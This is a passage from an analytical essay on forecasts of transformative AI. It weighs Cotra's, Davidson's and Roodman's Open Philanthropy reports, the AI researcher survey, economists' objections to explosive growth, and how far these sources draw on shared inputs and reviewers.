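Part of Karnofsky's conclusion holds under either wording. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, and even the average for full automation reached 10% in that year. Both curves are evidence against the claim that AI researchers as a group dismissed the possibility. However, a minority who gave high probabilities raised the averages considerably. In 2023, among respondents who estimated the chance of full automation within 20 years, the median estimate was 2% and the mean was about 12%.

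The survey offers much less support for a median around 2050 or 2060. If Cotra's model had given a median of 2138, the other half of the same survey could have been cited in its support. The survey favours 2050 over 2138 only if there is some reason to trust the HLMI wording other than its match with her forecast, since relying on that match would be circular. Karnofsky wrote in his summary that his probabilities "aren't too far off from what AI researchers seem to predict", but his 50% for 2060 matches one group of researchers and is about 30 percentage points above the other.

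The survey answers are too sensitive to wording to show how much sooner PASTA would come than HLMI. Respondents did distinguish HLMI from its effects when asked directly. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. These medians were the same in all three surveys. Using the HLMI date as the date for faster growth therefore leaves out a delay that the researchers thought likely.

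The surveys can't establish when researchers expect advanced AI, but they are more useful for tracking changes in opinion, because an error that affects a question every time it appears will largely cancel out in comparisons between years. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect both milestones sooner, and in the fixed-probabilities answers to each question, the change was too large to be chance.

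## The economic reports, which ask whether world growth could become ten times faster

The AI researchers in the survey expected technological progress to speed up some time after machines outperform people at every task. Two Open Philanthropy reports use the history of economic growth to examine the prospect of such a speed-up. In 2020, Roodman projected future growth from the past 12,000 years of growth. In 2021, Davidson asked whether economics gives a good reason to reject Cotra's forecast of transformative AI.

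### Roodman's model of world output

Over the long run, the world economy has tended to double faster as it has become larger. If it had always grown by 3% a year, it would always have taken about 23 years to double. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman fitted a model of this acceleration to estimates of world output. The estimates start at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and end at about $74 trillion in 2019.

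He explained the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles its labour, capital and skills over a generation, output doubles, because there are now two copies of the old economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy gets twice as much from the same inputs, so output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples and output rises ninefold to 36.

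Taken literally, this process reaches infinite output on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman added random shocks to his model to represent events such as the Black Death, hoping they would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The fitted model still almost always reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047. He concluded that the model must stop being accurate before then, though growth could still become very fast.

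World output is the only quantity in the fitted model, so the model doesn't include computers, AI researchers, or a date when machines match people. Roodman mentions AI only in his interpretation, where he calls it "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion.

### Where 2043 to 2065 comes from

Karnofsky summarised the model as implying explosive growth (above 30% a year) by 2043 to 2065. According to Davidson, the model gives a 10% chance of reaching that rate by 2034, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2065. Karnofsky's range therefore leaves out the earlier half of the forecast.

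The model fits recent history poorly. Growth was faster than it predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower since 1990. Its median prediction for growth in 2019 is about 7%, roughly twice the actual rate. Because the model treats this shortfall as a temporary fluctuation, it predicts that growth will soon jump back up.

Davidson built a version that starts from the actual growth rate. That rate has risen by about 40% on average each time the economy has doubled. If growth of 3.5% a year kept rising in this way, it would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 65 years. Davidson's version draws each change at random from the historical record, with more weight on recent changes. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance that it happens by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

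The dates also depend on which centuries the data cover:

| Data used | Median date, Roodman's model | Median date, Davidson's version |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2020 | 2043 | 2093 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1600 | 2951 | 2166 |
| 1800 to 2020 | 2213 | 2302 |

Of these three datasets, only the one that spans the industrial revolution gives a date this century. If that revolution was a one-off jump, a smooth curve drawn through it will exaggerate the continuing acceleration in growth. The ancient data are too uncertain to show whether it was.

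### What Davidson's report was testing

In his post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson illustrated growth of 30% a year with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

Davidson looked for strong evidence that growth will stay near 3% until 2100, which would count against Cotra's growth-based forecast. He relied on other work for estimates of when advanced AI would arrive.

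In standard projections, income per person grows by 1–3% a year until 2100. Most of them assume that technology will keep improving at a constant rate, as it roughly has since 1900. Davidson examined two statistical models in which 30% growth would be more than 25 standard deviations from the average. But these models assume that the long-run growth rate is constant, so they are not evidence that it will stay constant.

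Davidson considered a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues the most compelling evidence against explosive growth in the standard forecasts. No expert surveyed gave even a 10% chance that growth in income per person would average more than 6% a year until 2100. However, the experts rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10, and the survey gave them twentieth-century growth rates but no information about earlier accelerations or advanced AI.

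### Why growth stopped accelerating around 1880

Davidson's main explanation for past acceleration is a feedback loop between ideas and people. For example, a population might need 100 new ideas, such as better farming techniques, before it can double. A small population might take 3,000 years to think of them. Once it has doubled, more people are having ideas, so the next 100 might take 1,000 years, and the 100 after that only 300.

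The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this by comparing five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. The larger a region's population at the start, the more advanced its technology was by 1500, without exception. But most papers on long-run growth emphasise a one-off change around the industrial revolution. On that view there is less reason to expect AI to speed up growth, although Davidson thought anyone who holds it should explain why no further jump could happen.

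The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children even as they became wealthier. New ideas still raised incomes but no longer led to more people. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year. Davidson thought even this rate probably depended on an exponentially growing number of researchers, because ideas become harder to find. Growth in the number of researchers should slow as population growth slows. He therefore thought slower economic growth was the most likely outcome without advanced AI.

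### What AI would have to replace

AI could restore the loop if people could build AI workers as they now build machines. More ideas would create more wealth and better computers, which would provide more AI workers to come up with further ideas. Davidson used laptops as an example. After the first 10 billion, another billion would add little to output because there would be too few people to use them. If AI systems could do everything a person does with a laptop, the number of people would no longer limit output.

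One of his models shows how large a change this requires. Let c be capital's share of the contribution to output, and assume it is the same in research as in the rest of the economy. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as a study of American research suggests, growth keeps accelerating when:

c / (1 − c) > 3

Capital's share is now about 0.4, so the left side is about 0.67. The share would have to reach 0.75 to meet the threshold. If AI could replace workers completely, capital would take over labour's share. Capital's share might then be 0.9, with the rest going to land and natural resources, and the left side would be 9.

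Davidson gave this exact threshold only limited weight. He concluded more broadly that explosive growth would require AI to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. If AI could take over only production or only research, only some plausible versions of the models would predict explosive growth. His rough minimum was a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a top-quality person could do remotely. He expected such workers to develop the necessary robots quickly.

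### How Davidson reached "at least 10%"

Davidson multiplied two probabilities:

P(human-level AI in time) × P(explosive growth, given such AI) > 30% × 1/3 = 10%

"In time" meant "by 2080", because in some of his models growth takes a few decades to reach 30%. He got the first probability by combining three existing forecasts.

| Source | Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
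| Cotra's framework, with Davidson's adjustments | 50% | 70% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 45% | 15% |
| Davidson's own prior | 15% | 15% |

The weighted average is 44%. Cotra's best guess for 2080 was about 70%, but Davidson gave less weight to her short-horizon anchor and suspected that explosive growth might require more capable AI. Unlike Karnofsky, Davidson used the answers to both of the survey's main questions, about 60% and 30%, and took the midpoint as the survey figure.

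The second probability came from Davidson's study of growth theory. He gave 80% weight to theories in which new ideas are the main source of growth, since these imply that AI workers would cause explosive growth. He raised this to 90% because some rival theories imply the same, then lowered it back to 80% because the models might fail in a world where machines can replace everyone. Finally, he allowed a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, though he had done very little research on this question. Multiplying 80% by the remaining 75% gives 60%.

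Multiplying these central estimates gives about 26%. Davidson added a small chance of explosive growth without AI and rounded the total to 30%, though he said that on another day he might have put it as low as 15% or as high as 60%. The published "at least 10%" uses deliberately cautious estimates of both factors. Even the central figure is far below Cotra's 80% for transformative AI.

Davidson's work on growth supplied only the second factor, so any change in the forecasts of when AI will arrive would change the result, even without new findings in economics.

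### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the report and found it balanced, but thought 30% growth was "very unlikely". He first questioned Davidson's argument that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Jones said this ratio depends on an uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth seem possible. In his view, history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

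Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive to the starting point. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong.

Jones's main objection was that economic growth is limited by whatever the economy remains bad at. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent, because its products have become cheap. Computing power has grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up the economy as a whole. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but building more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too, since an AI physicist might need a larger particle collider to test its theories and would have to wait for people to build it.

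Davidson replied that the economy could grow a great deal before such limits applied. Average income worldwide was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. If AI allowed everyone to live like them within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year without much new infrastructure. Jones answered that poor countries often fail to use technology that already exists because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage of skilled workers.

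Jones and Davidson also disagreed about partial automation. Jones calculated that if AI automated half of all economic tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. The size of the gain depends on how easily plentiful goods can replace scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds, while Jones's result would require about 0.37 in the same formula.

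Even a fourfold rise would provide only about five years of growth at 30%. Davidson's probability estimate required more than ten years of such growth, which means nearly a 14-fold rise. For growth to last that long, AI would have to start providing other things people value, and Davidson suggested robots and much longer lives. Jones still considered sustained growth of 30% very extreme, but thought a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible.

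He also expected pilots, doctors and other workers to resist being replaced. Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays, but thought that if one region allowed full automation, it would grow so fast that others would follow or be left behind.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) rated how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do nearly all human work. They worked at Epoch AI, and Open Philanthropy supported the project.

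They considered it unlikely that any of these five would prevent it:

- regulation
- shortages of inputs such as land and energy
- slow automation
- AI systems too unreliable to deploy widely
- official statistics that miss the growth

They rated the other four very unlikely: research becoming much harder, people preferring human-made goods and services, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and physical limits.

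On regulation, they noted that England banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers defeated the bans. On land and energy, they estimated that the economy could grow at least a hundredfold before reaching hard limits, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30% a year. They found the objection that automation could be slow more compelling than most. If full automation multiplied output by 10,000 but took 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year, but they thought 30 to 40 years was the slowest plausible transition.

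They also showed that explosive growth might not require better technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Using Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computation and the hardware prices of the time, they estimated that a human-equivalent AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested at least 20% of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year. But if the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith guessed, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices.

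In their model of partial automation, displaced workers move to the tasks that AI can't do, so output rises more than in Davidson's calculation. If a tenth of tasks remained for people and the elasticity was one half, output would rise a hundredfold. The growth rate would depend on how many years the rise took.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century, and called probabilities below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson's estimate for the same step was similar, at 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu described his estimate as a 30% chance conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but 30% was his overall figure, which already included the chance that such AI does not arrive in time.

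The conclusions of newer work still depend on how far AI can replace people. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* discussed a growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which the slow growth of the human workforce is the main thing holding back economic growth. Coey suggested adding a stock of "digital labor" that grows with investment, much like Davidson's AI workers. Coey also suggested letting people and AI perform the hardest tasks together, so that better machines also make workers more productive. Both changes could make growth faster, but Coey had not built a model to test them.

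AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected less disruption. They thought most people would still be working in 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* questions whether they had fully taken in the rapid scenario or thought much about AI's effect on growth. Davidson had similar doubts about the 2018 survey of growth experts.

### Observed effects on growth

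Davidson agreed that signs of explosive growth should appear in parts of the economy before they appear in world output. The economist William Nordhaus had looked for such signs in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. These results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but barely changed his probability for 2050 to 2100.

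AI has since become visible in American growth figures, mainly through construction and equipment. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. Furman added that the economy would still have grown without the boom, and that lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

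Productivity matters more to Davidson's argument than this spending does. His feedback loop needs the machines in data centres, but it also needs them to do work that people would otherwise do. If they did so on a large scale, output per hour of human work should rise quickly.

Sources disagree on whether this has begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported one expert's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investment. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put 2025 productivity growth at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gave a measured rate of about 2.5%, but argued that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting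 for how intensively businesses used their workers and equipment. All these rates are a small fraction of what explosive growth would require.

Weak productivity gains at this stage are only limited evidence about later decades. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that technologies with many uses usually become better and cheaper first, then companies invest in them and adopt them, and only later do measurable gains appear across the economy. An ordinary technology and one that would eventually cause explosive growth could look much the same while companies were still building and adopting it. The figures count most strongly against the early part of Roodman's forecast, which put a 10% chance on growth above 30% by 2034.

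## How far the reports draw on one another

Davidson based his estimate of explosive growth partly on Cotra's forecast, the survey and his own prior, so his result can't also count as evidence for them. The other reports borrow from one another in similar ways. This matters because agreement between two sources is evidence only if they could have disagreed. A second newspaper's story about a strike, for example, helps confirm the first only if the paper did its own reporting.

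The Open Philanthropy reports are only partly independent, because their authors shared some inputs and chose others for themselves. Suppose two forecasts each favour the early arrival of AI by a factor of 4. By Bayes' rule, together they favour it by a factor of 16 if they were made independently, but only by a factor of 4 if one was copied from the other. For partly independent forecasts, the combined factor lies between 4 and 16.

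### The borrowed inputs

| Input | Author | Where others used it |
|---|---|---|
| The brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second | Carlsmith | Cotra's model; the lifetime rule and late start dates in Davidson's prior |
| Future price of computation, and the top of the range for spending | Cotra | The compute rules in Davidson's prior |
| Animal evolution took about 10^41 FLOP | Cotra | The evolution rule in Davidson's prior |
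| World output since 10,000 BCE | Roodman | Davidson's own projection of growth |
| Transformative AI means growth of 20–30% a year | Cotra | The question behind Davidson's growth report |

Carlsmith wrote in his report for Open Philanthropy that Cotra's investigation "draws on my analysis". In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used his estimate of the brain's computation to set how much computation a transformative model would perform. She also used his figures for how often synapses fire, along with human typing speeds and reaction times, to estimate how many parameters such a model would have. More parameters require more training data. For her neural network anchors, a tenfold error in Carlsmith's estimate would therefore change the training requirement more than tenfold.

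Davidson took Carlsmith's estimate directly. He multiplied it by the number of seconds in 30 years to get 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, and by the number in two weeks to get the 10^21 FLOP that marks his latest start date. His lifetime rule, which has 10% of the central weight, uses the same idea as Cotra's lifetime anchor, but she raised her median for that anchor to 10^28 FLOP, while he assumed an even chance of AGI by 10^24. If Carlsmith's figure were ten times too low, Cotra's dates would be too early and Davidson's lifetime rule would be too optimistic. Davidson's evolution rule, which has 15% of the weight, uses Cotra's own figure.

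All of Davidson's compute rules also need a forecast of how large training runs will be in 2036. He took the expected hundredfold fall in the price of computation from Cotra's draft. He also took his upper figure for spending on the largest run, $100 billion, from the high end of her forecast, but chose the lower figure, $100 million, himself.

Davidson admitted that using biological estimates "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". He kept them because their results were broadly similar to those of his other method for computation, which he thought made the findings more robust. But the similarity is partly built in, because the same forecasts of price and spending enter every version:

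| Compute rule | AGI by 2036 if spending reaches $100 million | AGI by 2036 if spending reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value of research and computation | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |

Changing the spending forecast nearly doubles all three results. If that forecast is wrong, the three rules will be wrong together.

A shared input can also move two forecasts in opposite directions. Cotra and Davidson both used OpenAI's study of progress in image recognition, Cotra to estimate how fast algorithms improve and Davidson to estimate that doubling all past AI research is worth about 5.5 doublings of computation. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, as later data from Epoch AI suggested, Cotra's dates move earlier. But in Davidson's rule, research becomes about twice as valuable relative to computation, so growth in computation counts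 for less. With spending of $100 million, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 7% to about 4%. His overall forecast would hardly change, because this rule has only 5% of the weight.

### The prior without the compute rules

Davidson published his weights in enough detail for a reader to remove the compute rules and see what is left. His calendar-year rule gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 and his researcher-year rule gives 7.9%. Each has a weight of 0.3, and the possibility that AGI can never be built has a weight of 0.1. These weights add up to 0.7, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

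(0.3 × 4.2% + 0.3 × 7.9%) / 0.7 ≈ 5.2%

Davidson's published figure is 8%, rounded from 7.5%. The 5.2% is rough because it uses the starting weights, before Davidson adjusted them for the failure to build AGI by 2020. The adjustment gives more weight to the calendar-year rule and to the possibility that AGI is impossible, because failure was more likely under both. Including it lowers the 5.2% to about 4.8%.

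A similar calculation for 2100, using Davidson's assumptions about the number of researchers, gives roughly 15% without the compute rules, instead of 20%. The rules therefore have little effect on the gap between his forecast for 2100 and Cotra's 80%. They matter more for 2036, where the two forecasts are closest. Cotra's figure for that year was about 15%, which is nearly twice Davidson's published figure and about three times his figure without the compute rules.

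The recalculation removes more than Cotra's influence, because Davidson could have made his own forecasts of computing prices and spending. It was already clear in 2020 that computation was getting cheaper and that companies were spending more on it. With independent forecasts, his compute rules might still have raised the result well above 5%. The price and spending forecasts he borrowed were also among those that turned out fairly accurate in the assessment Astral Codex Ten reported.

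### What the growth report takes from the others

Davidson opened his growth report with Cotra's definition of transformative AI and her probabilities. He described the probabilities as "broadly consistent" with expert surveys and plausible priors. His notes there cite one survey, by Grace and colleagues, and one source of priors, his own earlier report.

That report does not support the comparison for 2100, since even its high case reaches only 35%, compared with Cotra's 80%. The high case also assumed the $100 billion of spending from the top of Cotra's range. A reader who saw only the word "consistent" could think three separate sources agreed, when one was far below the other two.

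The growth report's final probability depends heavily on Cotra's forecast. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080 at 44%, and 35 of those percentage points come from his adjusted version of her forecast. The survey contributes about 7 and his prior about 2. If the adjusted forecast had been 30% instead of 50%, the total would have fallen to 30%, and his probability of explosive growth would have fallen by almost a third without any change in his view of economics.

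Part of Davidson's analysis of growth depends on Roodman's numbers, but none of it depends on Cotra's. His alternative projection uses Roodman's estimates of world output, reduced to 16 points between 5000 BCE and 2019, with output doubling from each point to the next, so errors in the ancient figures would affect both his projection and Roodman's. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of both of Davidson's reports, looked separately for evidence that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. He found very little evidence of smooth acceleration and considered his data highly unreliable.

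Sharing data did not force the two projections to agree, since their median dates for explosive growth are 50 years apart.

### Shared authors, advisers and reviewers

The people involved also overlapped. Davidson wrote two of the five reports, one on growth and one on priors. Karnofsky prompted the growth report, and Cotra gave Davidson what he called "extensive guidance and support" with it. Nick Beckstead, another colleague, prompted the report on priors. Garfinkel, Carl Shulman and Phil Trammell reviewed drafts of both reports in depth. Roodman reviewed a draft of the growth report and also wrote *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2021).

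Davidson's prior is also linked to the survey. Katja Grace, who led the survey, commented on the prior. Tom Adamczewski checked the prior's calculations and built its online calculator, and years later he reanalysed the survey data.

Cotra's report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though she warned that it did not represent either man's views. Amodei was also one of the three advisers whose conversations with Karnofsky shaped the 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years. The similar figures in Cotra's report and Karnofsky's 2016 post therefore support each other less than they would if the two had relied on different experts.

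An author can take comments on a draft without adopting the reviewer's numbers, and Garfinkel's doubts show that reviewers could disagree with an author. The greater risk is that people who talk regularly will overlook the same problem. Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that discussion of these topics was "too small, homogeneous and insular". He recalled that he and his colleagues had suspected for years, based on arguments "mostly or perhaps entirely picked up from other people", that this century might be the most important in history. They then commissioned the reports and outside reviews to state those arguments clearly enough for critics to challenge them.

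The people who chose the questions already found a particular conclusion plausible, and their choice of questions may have favoured it. But they also published results that were awkward for them, including a prior of only 20% by 2100 and Davidson's estimate of at least a 25% chance that growth will slow substantially.

### Reasons to think the sources are partly independent

The survey results could not have been based on the reports, because AI researchers answered the survey in 2016, four years before the earliest report appeared. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, but the probabilities came from the researchers who responded, so the connection is much weaker than a shared calculation would be. Other surveys produced similar dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues with a median of 2068 and a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues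 with a median of 2060, both for roughly human-level machine intelligence.

Influence in the other direction is harder to rule out. The 2016 results had been public for three years when Cotra finished her draft, and she chose the weights on her anchors by judgement. Knowing that researchers expected high-level machine intelligence around 2061 could have made a median near 2050 seem more reasonable to her. This possibility is a reason not to treat the two dates as fully independent.

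Two of the three kinds of rule in Davidson's prior, those based on calendar years and researcher-years, do not draw on Cotra's report. In the central case, where both start in 1956, neither uses an estimate of the brain's computation.

The outside reviews of Cotra's report and Davidson's two reports make mistakes in each less likely, but they don't make the reports independent of one another. An economist could approve Davidson's treatment of growth theory without checking Cotra's forecast of when AI would arrive.

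Davidson also disclosed the borrowing in one paragraph of his Open Philanthropy post on growth, where he explained that Cotra had built on Carlsmith's work and that he had used a different approach for his own prior. Readers can therefore trace the shared inputs and discount them, though Karnofsky's table makes them easy to miss because it gives each angle a separate row.

### How many separate lines of evidence there are

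After allowing for the borrowing, there are three largely separate lines of evidence about when advanced AI will arrive:

- **Computation.** This combines Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, Cotra's model and the compute rules in Davidson's prior.
- **The record of past research.** This is Davidson's prior without the compute rules, which gives about 5% by 2036.
- **The opinions of AI researchers.** The survey's two main questions produced very different dates, but they are two ways of measuring the same group's views and count as one line.

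Economic history and growth theory provide a fourth line of evidence, about whether and when growth could accelerate. Roodman's model contains no information about AI, so it can't have borrowed from Cotra's report, yet its median date for infinite output, 2047, is close to her median. But this agreement depends on how the data are projected, since Davidson's projection from the same data doesn't reach even 30% growth until 2093.

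Karnofsky's 2016 estimate does not add a fifth line, because the surveys, hardware trends and advisers behind it overlap with the evidence above.

Two of the three lines about AI itself, Cotra's model and the survey's question about high-level machine intelligence, give a median near the middle of the century. Davidson's median is after 2100 with or without the compute rules.

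## What it takes to turn each forecast into the others

Karnofsky's table lists a median of 2055 for the biological anchors forecast and 2060 for the survey. The first is a date for transformative AI and the second for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so comparing them requires a conversion. In his footnote, Karnofsky converted them by treating every row as describing something at least as capable as PASTA, his term for AI that automates science and technology. If that is right, each row gives a minimum for the probability of PASTA.

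### Testing the footnote row by row

HLMI implies PASTA. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a laboratory, including the physical ones. HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than people, which PASTA does not. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2060 should therefore give PASTA at least a 50% chance by then.

Davidson's AGI is a harder case because it covers only cognitive tasks. A program without a body can plan physical work, such as mixing reagents or building prototypes, but can't carry it out. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this could significantly limit AI's effect on growth, but adds that AI might design robots able to do every physical task and then control them remotely.

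Whether Davidson's AGI would count as PASTA also depends on how broadly one reads the definition of PASTA. When Karnofsky imagined training such a system, he listed actions such as downloading papers, designing experiments and writing instructions for them, and designing manufacturing processes. Davidson's AGI could do all of this at a computer. But in the same post, Karnofsky wrote that PASTA exists once some set of AI systems can do everything in science and technology that used to require a person. AGI meets this broader definition only if physical laboratory work is not an obstacle.

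In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson modelled how quickly AI might go from doing some cognitive tasks to doing all of them. His "wild guess" was that if unlimited AGIs did all the cognitive work but had no additional machines or equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and progress in computer hardware research would become about 100 times faster. If these figures are roughly right, a shortage of equipment would hold back hardware research much less than it would hold back the economy, and AGI would come close to PASTA in that field. Medicine might be different, since a drug trial can't end before the patients have had time to respond.

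Transformative AI, which Cotra defined by its effect on growth, neither clearly implies PASTA nor follows from it. AI could speed up growth without taking over science, since Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that cheap AI workers in ordinary jobs might be enough. Cotra told AXRP that she had in mind one model, or a cluster of similar ones, that could together automate "a lot of tasks", enough to speed up growth as much as her definition requires. Her description doesn't require those tasks to include all of science.

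AI could also take over science without making the economy grow ten times faster. The appendices to Davidson's growth report contain a model that shows why. Let a be the combined share of labour and capital in production, with the rest going to land and natural resources, and let b be the same share in research. Let r measure how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth then keeps accelerating under these conditions:

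- If AI can replace people in both research and production: b / (1 − a) > r
- If AI can replace people only in research: b > r

The study of American research that Davidson used implies that r is about 3. If both shares are 0.9, replacing people everywhere easily meets the condition, since 0.9 / 0.1 is 9. Replacing them only in research can't meet it, whatever the share, because b can't exceed 1. In this case, PASTA alone would not produce ever faster growth, though it could produce a temporary burst.

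Davidson thought other realistic values would give a different answer. He also described a simple model in which rapid progress in building AI systems is enough to speed up the whole economy. Cotra pictured a remote worker who could do scientific research, so her forecast may fit PASTA fairly well, although her definition doesn't guarantee it.

Roodman's extrapolation contains no AI milestone, so using his dates for PASTA requires assuming that AI would cause the explosive growth. Davidson's figures make this assumption look fairly safe. He gave explosive growth only a 2% chance if sufficiently advanced AI does not arrive in time, though he thought 5–10% would also be reasonable. The alternatives he had in mind were brain emulation and radical biotechnology. On his central estimates, AI accounts for about 96% of the probability of explosive growth. So the main reason to doubt Roodman's dates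 as dates for PASTA is the extrapolation itself.

### Why matching medians do not give a date for PASTA

If every row did give a valid minimum, medians of 2055 and 2060 would mean that PASTA has at least an even chance of arriving by those years. Its own median could be slightly earlier, such as 2054, or much earlier, such as 2030.

It can make sense to average several estimates of one event, but someone who accepts several minimums should use the highest, because it implies the others. The three rows with percentages give 70%, 80% and 20% by 2100. If Karnofsky accepted all three as minimums, he should have given PASTA at least 80%, but he put the chance of something PASTA-like at about two thirds.

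This is consistent, because a minimum applies only to people who accept the forecast behind it. An AI researcher who gives HLMI a 70% chance by 2100 must give PASTA at least 70%, but Karnofsky could think the researcher overconfident. His figure does suggest he treated the rows as rough estimates of a single event. The footnote explains why those estimates might be too low for PASTA, but not how he weighed that against his other doubts about them.

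The difference in difficulty between the milestones also can't explain why Davidson's prior is so much lower than the survey's forecast. Davidson described his AGI as slightly less demanding than HLMI, partly because it leaves out physical tasks, so AGI should be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. Yet his prior gives AGI a 13% chance by 2060, while the survey gives HLMI about 50%. Converting the survey's figure into one for AGI could only raise it, which would widen the gap.

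### What a ten-year difference would do

Karnofsky wrote that he did not consider the underestimate "a major issue", but he gave no figure for it. The survey row allows a rough check. It puts the probability of HLMI at about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100.

Suppose that PASTA arrives exactly ten years before HLMI. The chance of PASTA by 2036 is then the chance of HLMI by 2046. A straight line from 20% in 2036 to 50% in 2060 rises by 1.25 percentage points a year, which gives:

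20% + (10 × 1.25%) = 32.5%

The same method works for other gaps.

| Years from PASTA to HLMI | PASTA by 2036 | PASTA by 2060 | Median for PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 2060 |
| 5 | 26% | 53% | 2055 |
| 10 | 33% | 55% | 2050 |
| 20 | 45% | 60% | 2040 |

A ten-year gap hardly changes the probability for 2060, because the survey curve rises slowly after that year. The same gap raises the probability for 2036 by more than half. Karnofsky's headline figures, more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, would both still be reasonable, so his remark is fair as a defence of them. The difference matters more to a grantmaker deciding how much to spend on work that must produce results within 15 years.

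Nobody has measured the gap between PASTA and HLMI, but Davidson's 2023 report offers some guidance. He estimated the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His median was three years, with a 20% chance of more than 10 years and a 10% chance of more than 20.

AI that can do essentially all of science could presumably do at least a fifth of all cognitive work. If so, the gap between PASTA and the automation of all cognitive tasks is no longer than the period Davidson estimated, and the chance that it exceeds ten years is at most about one in five. This supports Karnofsky's remark. The gap between PASTA and HLMI could be longer, because HLMI includes physical tasks and good robots might take longer to develop.

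For comparison, Cotra raised her own probability for 2036 by 20 percentage points in her 2022 update, and a lower milestone was one of several changes behind the increase.

### Cotra's 80% against Davidson's 10%

The sharpest conflict is between two figures in Davidson's growth report. Cotra's probability of AI that drives world growth of 20–30% a year by 2100 is about 80%, while Davidson's probability of growth above 30% a year this century is at least 10%.

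The two are technically compatible, since 80% is also "at least 10%". But Davidson's central estimate was about 30% in the report and about 25% in his post for Open Philanthropy, both far below 80%. One reviewer of Davidson's work remarked that he seemed more sceptical of explosive growth than most people at the organisation.

One way to reconcile the figures is to treat Cotra's 80% as the probability of sufficiently capable AI and multiply it by the probability that such AI leads to explosive growth. Davidson put the second probability at one third in his cautious estimate and 60% in his central one.

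| Chance of sufficiently capable AI | If one third leads to explosive growth | If 60% leads to explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 80% by 2100 | 27% | 48% |
| Davidson's weighted average: 44% by 2080 | 15% | 26% |
| Davidson's prior: 20% by 2100 | 7% | 12% |

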